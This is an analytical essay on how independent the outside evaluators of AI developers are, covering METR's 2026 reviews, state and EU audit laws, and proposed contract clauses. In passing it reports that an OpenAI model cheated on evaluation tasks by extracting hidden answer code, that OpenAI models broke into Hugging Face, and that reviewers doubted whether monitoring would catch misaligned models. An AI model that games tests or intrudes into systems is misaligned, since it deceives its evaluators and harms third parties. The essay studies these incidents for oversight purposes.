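| Apollo (OpenAI) | Full, as far as is known | Partial: approved contacts, limited access and redactions | None known | Partial at most: OpenAI chose it; payment unknown |
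| Goodfire (OpenAI) | Partial: it helps debug the training that it assesses | Unknown | None known | Partial at most: OpenAI chose it; payment unknown |
| METR (OpenAI) | Full, as far as is known | Partial: it sets priorities, but within one run and on agreed terms | None known | Partial: METR's policy is to take no fee, but OpenAI chose it and controls its access |
| Transluce (OpenAI) | Full, as far as is known | Partial: OpenAI decides on extra access and bars results on internal models | None known | Partial: no fee, but OpenAI approves its staff and controls its access |

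The outside evaluators are least independent in their credentials. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced that a release needs an evaluator's signature, so either could release a model that every evaluator thought dangerous. The evaluators also depend on the developers for their own credentials, because they work on devices the companies supply.

OpenAI chose the training run that METR will examine, but it chose the largest one, and selecting by size gives a developer less room to pick a run that happened to go well.

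### Payment, ownership and the power to end access

METR has a policy of not accepting payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Its funding comes mainly from donations. This makes it much less financially dependent on the companies it evaluates than an audit firm is on its clients, but a full profile of its independence would also have to cover its donors.

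Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI for its pilot either. OpenAI will cover the computing costs, but this matters little if Transluce can use the computing only for this work.

Accenture's case is more complicated. Its revenue was about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture in fees, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of revenue. Accenture would easily pass the accountants' 15% test, but Arthur Andersen would have passed it too. The figure for Faculty, which leads the work, would be far more informative. Accenture may also dislike bad news about a product its staff use heavily.

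An evaluator's ownership can create a conflict of interest even when its fees don't. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's evaluators, has had a competitor of OpenAI as a shareholder since Anthropic invested in it in 2025. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its autonomy, but it still has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI if it might one day sell to them.

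All seven arrangements are voluntary, so a developer can decline to renew access and may be able to end it sooner. Transluce's six weeks run from early December to mid-January. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore be finishing its first report while negotiating access for the second.

Transluce has reduced this pressure by announcing that it will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will also describe its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If OpenAI cut Transluce's access after a harsh report, people would notice, which might deter OpenAI from doing so but wouldn't restore the access if it did.

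### METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report

On 20 October, METR published a review of part of a risk report that Anthropic had written in August. Anthropic had argued that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with this conclusion as their best guess but disputed much of the reasoning behind it.

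They thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This matters because models' abilities won't stay limited, and the same safeguards could be inadequate for a more capable model.

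Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. METR's reviewers saw them and concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers learned of this conclusion but could not examine the examples. They had to trust METR's judgement, though this was better than having only Anthropic's.

Jurkovic and colleagues relied heavily on Anthropic's account in their review, which they described as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. They did not have employee-like access, which Anthropic announced after it had engaged them. They could therefore judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence, but not whether the evidence was accurate or complete.

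Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions during Anthropic's review of their text, although they made minor changes in response to its comments. In full, a claim about their independence would read:

The three reviewers reached their conclusions about Anthropic's August report independently of the company, but no arrangement protected their freedom to publish. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but chose not to.

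This is good evidence that Anthropic tolerated criticism in October 2026, but weaker evidence about what it would do if a review threatened an important release.

### More access, more redactions

METR's reviews in 2026 differed both in what its staff could see and in what the company could cut.

| Review | Evidence from the developer | Developer's power over the text | Effect on the text |
|---|---|---|---|
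| Pilot with four developers, February to March | Their most capable internal models, with unedited reasoning | Redaction | No other important redactions, except where the report noted them |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Access to the model and its unedited reasoning; answers to a questionnaire; reports of incidents | Approval of the post | No changes to conclusions or tone |
| Anthropic on misalignment, 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto and redaction | No redactions |
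| Anthropic on AI research, 5 November | A private version of the risk report and extensive other data | Redaction of non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It showed that an evaluator could get access to unreleased models at several developers at the same time and still publish.

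The June evaluation illustrates how an outside test can end up relying on the developer. METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled human would need. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. The result was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider any of its figures robust.

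METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on test scores that OpenAI had shared. It was also reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported misbehaviour by the model. That reassurance is reasonable only if OpenAI had reported the worst of what it found. METR itself wrote that checking whether models were learning to evade monitoring would require deep access to internal systems.

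OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that "independent, trusted third party assessments play a critical role". Yet in June 2026 it still had the legal right to stop METR from sharing conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", a more modest description than many developers give of such reviews.

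By November, METR's position at Anthropic was better in most respects. It could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, and it had seen far more. But Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

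Greater access made METR better informed but left readers less able to check its reasoning. This is almost unavoidable, since an evaluator who sees more secrets has more to withhold. It would matter less if the evidence were clear, because another expert would probably read it the same way. When the evidence is ambiguous, readers need either a second evaluator who has seen the same material or good reason to trust the first.

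A second evaluator would be the better safeguard, as long as it didn't make too many of the same mistakes as METR. Anthropic could show the redacted evidence to Accenture or another evaluator without giving it to competitors, and publish whether the two evaluators agreed.

### Who chose the evaluators

The most obvious criticism is that Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators. Experts raised this concern with Reuters, and the Gujarat experiment gives it some support, though it did not isolate the effect of choice. A developer that can choose its evaluators may well come to prefer lenient ones, even if it picked demanding ones at first.

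The best argument for letting developers choose their own evaluators is, for now, that expertise is scarce. A developer that drew names at random from all consulting firms would get a worse review. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's pledge, but he calls the four evaluators good picks. A developer could keep most of the benefit of expertise by letting an outside body choose from a list of qualified evaluators.

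The field is short of methods as well as people. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the terms "verifying" and "auditing" promise more than the science can yet support, because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports similar doubts about the field. Without an agreed method, or written rules like those an accountant can consult, an evaluator has to rely on judgement, so any bias can affect the result more.

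### Friends, shared offices and former colleagues

Gyges argues that METR is not meaningfully independent of Anthropic, based partly on METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an auditor who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have a conflict of interest, and thinks METR might have to withdraw under the rules for accountants.

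METR also has professional ties to OpenAI. It began as part of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. Beth Barnes, who founded METR and co-wrote the October review, once worked at OpenAI.

These ties could make an evaluator lenient, but they could also help her find out what is going on and whom to ask. They don't show that any review was biased, and the published reviews contain real criticism. They do affect independence in appearance, and the IESBA code covers this kind of closeness under its familiarity threat. METR deserves credit for disclosing that "some staff" have ties, but readers can't tell from this whether the six people at Anthropic do.

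A more useful disclosure would cover each team that carries out a review. METR could state how many members recently worked for the developer or have a close friend or partner there, without naming anyone, and keep those with the closest ties off the team. That would be hard in such a small field, but a team of six is small enough to make it possible. OpenAI's arrangements include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for conflicts of interest. It would be better for someone other than the developer to do the screening, because a developer could also object to reviewers who are critical of it.

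Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and only has authority that Anthropic can revoke. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the officials who supervise banks from inside. The comparison is weak because a bank can't expel its supervisors or decide what they may publish. Anthropic's more careful statement that embedded evaluators make its accountability "more verifiable" is easier to defend.

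### Do unfavourable findings get published?

The evaluators' defenders can point to METR's publications. In October, METR criticised Anthropic's August report. In November, it agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to NPR, METR's companion assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research prompted concern among researchers and calls for new regulation.

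Reviews can also affect what a developer publishes. In May, METR (2026) released both an original and an updated review of an earlier Anthropic report because it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. It explained the differences in an appendix. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the non-public evidence METR used, including five passages missing from the public report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

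This record is encouraging but incomplete, because it includes only published reviews. While a developer can veto publication, the worst finding may go unpublished. The newer right to disclose redactions helps with this. METR's reviews have also tended to accept the developer's overall conclusion while disputing its reasons. Neither company has yet had to decide what to do when an embedded evaluator reports that a planned release would be unsafe.

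Access was also far worse before. In June, METR mostly had to query OpenAI's model and rely on what the company told it. By November, OpenAI had agreed to let METR examine a training run from the inside. Critics who compare the pilots only with Altman's promise risk overlooking this improvement. But it does not excuse calling limited access "employee-like", which might lead the public to trust the results more than the evaluators do.

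### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

By early October, OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers who had reportedly shared information with METR. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) concludes that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers speak out, regards the dismissals as evidence that self-policing is dangerous.

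Companies may legitimately dismiss people who leak secrets, so whether OpenAI acted fairly depends on what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. But even when a dismissal is justified, employees who see colleagues lose their jobs after talking to an evaluator may decide to say nothing, including about matters they are free to discuss.

An agreement that protects only the evaluator does not protect the employees it needs to hear from. Even if OpenAI kept every promise to METR about access and publication, METR could miss a serious fault because the engineer who knew about it was afraid to mention it. So the terms should also protect employees who answer an evaluator's questions in good faith, and give them a way to reach the evaluator without going through the company.

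## Writing independence into laws and contracts

Anthropic and OpenAI set most of the terms for their evaluators in 2026, and could offer worse ones next time. A law or binding contract is harder to change, but it protects a reviewer only from the parties and pressures it covers. Most texts so far ban a few obvious ties between reviewer and developer but let the developer choose and pay the reviewer.

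### Illinois: no financial interest in the other party

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require each large frontier developer to hire a third party every year for "an independent audit". The requirement applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

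The Act does not define "independent". Its main safeguard bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has "a financial interest in the other party". The developer also may not make the auditor's pay depend on the result. Kalkar and colleagues summarise this as a requirement that auditors be "financially independent", but the Act requires less than that. It expressly allows fees, so a firm that earned all its income from auditing one developer would probably qualify.

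The ban on financial interests also names only the developer, even though the Act defines "affiliate" and counts affiliates' revenue towards the $500 million. An auditor that owned shares in the developer's parent company might therefore be acceptable, although a court could read the rule more broadly. The audit provisions do not stop the developer from replacing a critical auditor the next year, or an auditor from taking a job with the developer as soon as the audit ends.

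The provisions on evidence are better. The auditor must have access to everything "reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. The report must describe the auditor's methods, the information it reviewed and any conflicts of interest among its staff, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer may then redact the report to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe and justify what it removes.

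The auditor has little control over what the audit covers, because the Act limits it to whether the developer complied with one section of the law. That section mostly requires the developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework, including its own thresholds for catastrophic risk. An auditor could therefore honestly report full compliance with a weak framework. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from making companies document their risk management to making them show that it works. The law goes some way in that direction, since auditors must assess internal controls, but a developer with good controls can still set its thresholds too high.

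### California: independent of one company or of the industry

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to decide by 2028 which bodies may call themselves independent verification organisations, or IVOs. One criterion, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, is whether an IVO maintains "independence from the party being assessed". This includes having "no operational or management dependence" on that party or its affiliates and reaching conclusions free of its control. An IVO may accept payment at "reasonable market rates" if the payment does not depend on the result.

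This definition is better than Illinois's because it includes affiliates and covers control over conclusions as well as money. But the agency only has to "consider" whether an IVO meets these criteria, so it could presumably approve one that doesn't. Developers don't have to hire an IVO, but one that does gets some legal benefit, because an audit under the state's standards counts as relevant evidence if someone later sues over harm from the developer's system. That gives the developer another reason to want a favourable audit.

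As SB 813 developed, it narrowed whom an IVO must be independent of. An earlier version made applicants audit their own "independence from industry", including their boards and funding, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. Under the final text, an IVO could earn most of its income from advising a developer's rivals and still count as independent of that developer. The narrower test is easier to meet in a small field. A good compromise would be to keep it but require each IVO to publish its income from every AI company. SB 813 partly does this by requiring IVOs to report each year any funding changes that bear on conflicts of interest.

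The companion law, AB 1405, covers auditors whether or not they are IVOs. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405*, anyone who conducts a covered AI audit from January 2029 must register with the state. Auditors may not look for a job with a company while auditing it. They also may not conduct an audit if they have any interest or relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" their independence or objectivity.

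An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law replaced these fixed periods with the general test. Keeping both would have been better, because a general test can catch ties that nobody thought to list, such as a close friendship, but an auditor can more easily persuade herself that she passes it.

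BSA, a trade association for software companies, argued that a state framework for IVOs was premature. That argument holds for test methods, which are still immature. But an auditor's shareholdings and job offers will be no easier to check later, so states can write rules about them now.

### Licensing the pool of evaluators

Connecticut and the sponsors of a bill in Congress want the government to decide which assessors are qualified. Kalkar and colleagues describe Connecticut's HB 5222, from May 2026, as a pilot in which the state can select up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against its own risk standards. Participation is voluntary, and companies that pass can get support for their position in civil lawsuits. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July, would require very large frontier developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce.

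A licence can keep out incompetent or obviously conflicted evaluators. It doesn't provide principal separation if the developer can pick any licensed evaluator, because evaluators would still compete for the developer's business. A licence also gives the government power over the evaluator. The Commerce Department promotes American industry, so a federal law should limit the grounds on which the department can revoke a licence. Ohio's HB 628, proposed in December 2025, would require evaluators to be independent of the whole AI industry and allow the state to revoke the licence of any evaluator that lost that independence.

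The federal bill could also affect Illinois, which lets developers comply with a designated federal law instead of parts of the state law if the federal audits are at least substantially equivalent. Audits under a loose federal definition of independence should fail that test, but Illinois officials would have to be willing to say so.

### Europe's audit rules and its AI code

The most detailed of these definitions is in Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which makes very large online platforms and search engines pay for an audit at least once a year. Auditors must be independent of the provider "and any legal person connected to that provider". They must not have sold the provider other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so in the 12 months after it. They may not audit the same provider for more than ten consecutive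 years or accept a fee that depends on the result. The provider must not hamper or unduly influence the audit.

Article 37 has stronger rules on consulting and connected companies than either state's law. But it still lets the provider choose its auditor, and it allows the same auditor to stay for ten years, which is long enough to become friendly with the client.

The EU has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes its requirement that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the models with the most serious risks. The code treats evaluators as independent if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer or its related companies, and if neither the developer nor those companies control their conclusions. California's wording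 is very similar, but it sets conditions for payment instead of requiring financial independence. This is more realistic for evaluators that charge fees, but it omits the most important part of the European test.

The code also excuses a developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator after an early search, or whose model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The first exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce. But a developer could qualify for it more easily by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept, so developers should have to publish the terms they offered.

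### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI companies signed in September 2026, is the weakest of these texts on independence. The companies voluntarily promised to hire an "external" auditor by 31 December, but the promise doesn't specify what the auditor must be external to, so it excludes little beyond their own employees. Kalkar and colleagues worry that this kind of self-regulation will devalue independent verification.

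The timetable adds to the problem. Reuters reported that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone knows what standards the auditors will apply. The companies could limit the harm by publishing each auditor's contract terms in January, including who can end the contract and who can cut material from the report.

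| Text | Independent of whom | Influences it restricts | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Financial interests; pay that depends on the result | The developer can replace its auditor every year |
| California SB 813 | The assessed party and its affiliates | Operational and management dependence; control of conclusions; pay that depends on the result | Nobody has to hire an IVO |
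| California AB 1405 | The audited company | Job-seeking during the audit; any relationship likely to impair independence | No fixed cooling-off period |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | The provider and connected companies | Related services; long tenure; pay that depends on the result | The provider chooses its auditor |
| EU code of practice | The developer and related companies | Financial, operational and management dependence; control of conclusions | Voluntary, with an exception if no evaluator is available |
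| White House Accord | Not stated | None beyond "external" | Almost everything |

Several of these texts ban fees that depend on the result. The ban is worth having, but few developers would write such a fee into a contract. An auditor is much more likely to worry about getting the next contract. Only the ten-year limit in Article 37 addresses that, by eventually ending the relationship.

### New York City's independent auditors

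New York City already has a legal definition of an independent AI auditor. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The city's rules define an independent auditor as someone "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment" on everything within the audit's scope. The SEC's rule for accountants uses the same phrase.

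The rules disqualify anyone who has ever been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool. They also disqualify anyone who, at any point during the audit, works for the employer or the tool's vendor, or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The definition separates roles well, and it requires independence from two parties, where most laws name only one. But the employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor, and the auditor can take a job with either as soon as the audit ends.

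Compliance proved to be a bigger problem than the definition. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to job applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers largely judge for themselves whether their tools do so. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer that posts nothing is ignoring the law or has no such tool.

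In December 2025, the state comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies, which suggests that the department's review was not thorough.

Neither study measured whether the auditors were in fact independent. They show that a definition of independence protects nobody if the reviewed party can decide that it needs no review and nobody checks that decision. Illinois should make it harder for developers to exempt themselves, because revenue and computing power are harder to dispute than the meaning of "substantially assist". It may have the same trouble with enforcement. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the Act provides for civil penalties but gives private citizens no right to sue, so enforcement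 will depend largely on how actively the state uses its powers.

### Terms that evaluators want

In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. The access conditions concern process separation, and the transparency conditions let readers see how the evaluator worked. Kalkar and colleagues take from 2025 work by Conrad Stosz and colleagues the rule that evaluators should step aside if they or their immediate family directly own shares in the company under review.

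In 2026 the forum also endorsed embedded assessments, subject to some minimum conditions. Charnock and colleagues draw on these for four requirements:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control. This protects their conclusions, but the contract still has to say what the developer may redact and who settles disagreements.
2. Evaluators disclose and manage relevant conflicts of interest. Disclosure alone leaves readers to work out whether a tie matters, so someone should also have the power to remove a conflicted evaluator from the team.
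3. Evaluators avoid significant commercial ties to the developer. A percentage would make "significant" checkable, and the accountants' 15% limit on income from one client is an obvious candidate.
4. Evaluators accept no payment or other reward that depends on the outcome. "Other reward" is a useful addition, because it could cover a promise of future work or better access.

These requirements apply to the evaluating organisation and its staff, but barely cover who appoints them. Brundage and colleagues come closer to that problem by proposing that auditors disclose all their financial relationships, including shares and fees. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot get a lenient auditor by offering better terms. People would have to wait before moving between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less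 dependent on the companies they audit.

A waiting period in both directions has a drawback when few people are qualified. An engineer who leaves a developer knows where its problems are likely to be, and a year's delay makes that knowledge less useful. I would apply a strict rule to reviewers leaving to join a developer, since the hope of a job there can affect their reviews. People coming from a developer could start reviewing other companies' models at once, and wait only before reviewing work they had taken part in.

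Charnock and colleagues discuss the contract in the most detail. They recommend giving evaluators the same access as the developer's senior staff who do similar work. The developer should grant requests for more access unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and it should tell the evaluator that reason. They also recommend a legal safe harbour, meaning a promise not to sue evaluators for good-faith work within the agreed scope. Without one, an evaluator who finds a way around a security control might hesitate to report it. The agreement should also preserve evaluators' whistleblowing rights.

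They consider, but do not recommend, an exit clause that would let a developer block publication as long as the evaluator could still disclose the review's purpose and dates. The clause might persuade a nervous developer to take part, but the public would learn less when the findings were worse. Readers could treat a blocked report as a bad sign, but they could not tell whether the evaluator had found a minor embarrassment or a serious danger.

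Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be able to take serious problems to someone with the power to act. The evaluator would first go to a named senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body. As embedded assessments mature, particularly serious concerns that are still unresolved after these steps should go to a government body. This would make it harder for managers to suppress a finding, though the evaluator would have no veto.

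### A fund that developers pay into but do not control

None of these contract terms changes who hires the evaluator. To change that, Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund. Companies would pay into it, and an administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. The proposal has precedents. Congress makes listed companies pay for the board that oversees their auditors, and since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that help fund the US regulator's review of their products.

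A review would go through these steps:

1. A law requires companies to pay fees in advance, on a sliding scale that reflects the likely work. A public body approves the fund's budget.
2. A separate oversight body decides which evaluators are qualified, and for what kind of work.
3. Qualified evaluators bid by submitting their written plans for the review.
4. A committee, whose members serve fixed terms, first rejects bids that are technically inadequate or insecure. It compares prices only among the rest. If several evaluators qualify, it rotates the work or holds a competition.
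5. The company may object to the chosen evaluator because of a documented conflict or a missing qualification, but cannot pick another.
6. The administrator pays for completed stages of the work. It does not pay more for a favourable result or for finding more faults, and it does not see the findings.

The last rule prevents the administrator from rewarding conclusions it likes. The ban on paying evaluators for each fault they report is also sensible, because such payments would give them a reason to report trivial faults.

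The fund would also keep a protected reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use. The reserve may be the most valuable part, since assigning auditors in Gujarat might not have worked without the repeat measurements.

### Capture, cost and too few evaluators

The administrator could come under the influence of the companies or the government. This would do more damage than the capture of one evaluator, because every evaluator would depend on the same buyer. At present, an evaluator that loses one developer's favour can look for work with another. If a central administrator quietly dropped evaluators for being critical, they would have no other buyer.

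Kalkar and colleagues would protect the administrator by giving companies and evaluators no part in governing it, making its rules public, and having an outside auditor check its accounts every year. They also suggest that a nongovernmental oversight body might be better insulated from political shifts. But the administrator would be part of that body while being governed separately, an arrangement that could easily fail in practice. The companies could also lobby for lower fees whenever the legislature reviewed the budget. Writing a fee formula into the law would help, as would publishing who bid for each review and why the winner was chosen. Researchers could then check whether harsh evaluators stopped getting work.

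The cost is easier to deal with. For example, a levy of 0.1% of revenue would take $500,000 a year from a developer at Illinois's $500 million threshold, and $20 million from one with revenue of $20 billion. These sums seem small compared with the harms the audits are meant to prevent. Kalkar and colleagues say that companies rather than users should bear the cost, but no law can fully ensure this, because companies may raise prices. The time needed to set up the new institutions may be a bigger drawback than the expense.

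The shortage of evaluators is the most serious objection. Suppose a state licenses five, the maximum in Connecticut's pilot. If two have recently advised the developer and a third is partly owned by a competitor, only two are left. They would take turns, and each could expect to evaluate the developer again soon. Letting the administrator choose between them would then do little to protect independence, and the developer could reasonably complain if neither firm had the right expertise.

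Kalkar and colleagues would spend part of the fund on training, shared methods and new entrants, and let small evaluators team up with specialists. This should help over several years, but not in time for the first reviews. Until then, the administrator could accept evaluators with minor conflicts of interest if it published those conflicts, and could have a second evaluator repeat part of their work. Waiting for a perfect pool of evaluators would be worse, because developers would keep choosing their own in the meantime.

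A fund also does not guarantee access. Even if the administrator sends an excellent evaluator, the developer can refuse to show her anything, so the law that creates the fund must also give evaluators a right to evidence.

### Model clauses

A developer and an evaluator can adopt much of this by contract, without a law. They need an appointing body to do what the fund's administrator would do. This could be a regulator, a university consortium or a nonprofit, as long as the developer cannot choose or remove its leaders. The clauses below are a starting point for a high-stakes review, and their numbers are negotiable.

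1. Roles. "No one may take part in the review who helped to build the system or its safeguards. The evaluator shall not sell the developer any other service during the review or for 12 months before or after it."
2. Process. "The evaluator shall decide the questions, methods and conclusions. The developer shall provide the evidence the evaluator requests, or explain each refusal in writing within five working days. The appointing body shall decide disputes. Any employee may speak to the evaluator in private, and the developer shall not punish anyone for doing so in good faith."
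3. Credentials. "The developer shall not release the system until its release software has verified the evaluator's signature on the exact version reviewed. Neither the developer nor its suppliers may hold, issue or replace the evaluator's signing key."
4. Principals. "The appointing body shall choose and instruct the evaluator and set its fee. The developer shall pay the full fee to the appointing body before work begins, whatever the result."
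5. Duration. "This agreement lasts three years, and the same evaluator may not serve a second term. The evaluator may extend any review by up to 30 days to pursue an unexpected finding."
6. Disclosure of changes. "Within ten working days, the evaluator shall publish any change in its ownership, funding or staff that affects its independence from the developer. It shall also report if the developer and its affiliates come to provide more than 15% of its income, including free computing."
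7. Publication. "The evaluator shall publish its report 30 days after sending the developer a draft. The developer may correct facts and request the removal of trade secrets, security details or personal data, but not of unfavourable findings. The appointing body shall decide disputed requests. The report shall mark each removal and state whether it affects a conclusion."
8. Termination. "Only the appointing body may end this agreement or the evaluator's access, and only for serious misconduct, a serious security breach or incapacity. It shall publish its reasons. The developer shall not sue the evaluator for good-faith work within the agreed scope."

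The fifth clause provides for an extension because investigations can take longer than planned. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators needed six days, and OpenAI agreed to the extra visits. An evaluator shouldn't have to rely on a company's goodwill to get that extra time.

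The eighth clause needs an exception for emergencies. The developer cannot wait for a hearing if it discovers that an evaluator's laptop is leaking model weights. The contract could let it suspend access for 48 hours, provided it tells the appointing body at once and the suspension ends automatically unless that body renews it.

Many developers will refuse the third clause, because it gives an outsider a veto over their products. An evaluator with little bargaining power should probably give up that clause before the second or the seventh. If it has good evidence and can publish, it can at least warn people about a dangerous release.

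### Repairing a weak clause

Suppose a developer's safety policy contains this invented promise:

> An independent external auditor will review the safety of our frontier models each year and share its findings as appropriate.

The developer could keep this promise by hiring a friendly consultant to read a summary of one model's tests and send a letter to the chief executive. "Independent" has no referent, "review" could mean almost anything, and "as appropriate" leaves publication to whoever decides what is appropriate, probably the developer. A repaired version might read:

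> Each year until December 2029, an auditor chosen by the appointing body will test every frontier model that we sell or use internally. The auditor will choose its tests, obtain evidence and reach conclusions independently of us, our affiliates and any investor that owns more than 5% of our shares. We will pay the auditor's fee in advance to the appointing body, and we cannot dismiss the auditor. The auditor will publish its report within 30 days of sending us a draft. We may ask it to remove trade secrets and security details, but the appointing body will decide what to remove, and the report will show what is missing.

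The new clause specifies whom the auditor is independent from, what that independence covers, what arrangement protects it and how long the arrangement lasts. It doesn't provide for credential separation, so the developer could still release a model before the auditor has finished. If the developer doesn't intend to wait, it should add: "We may release a model before the audit is complete, and will say so when we do."
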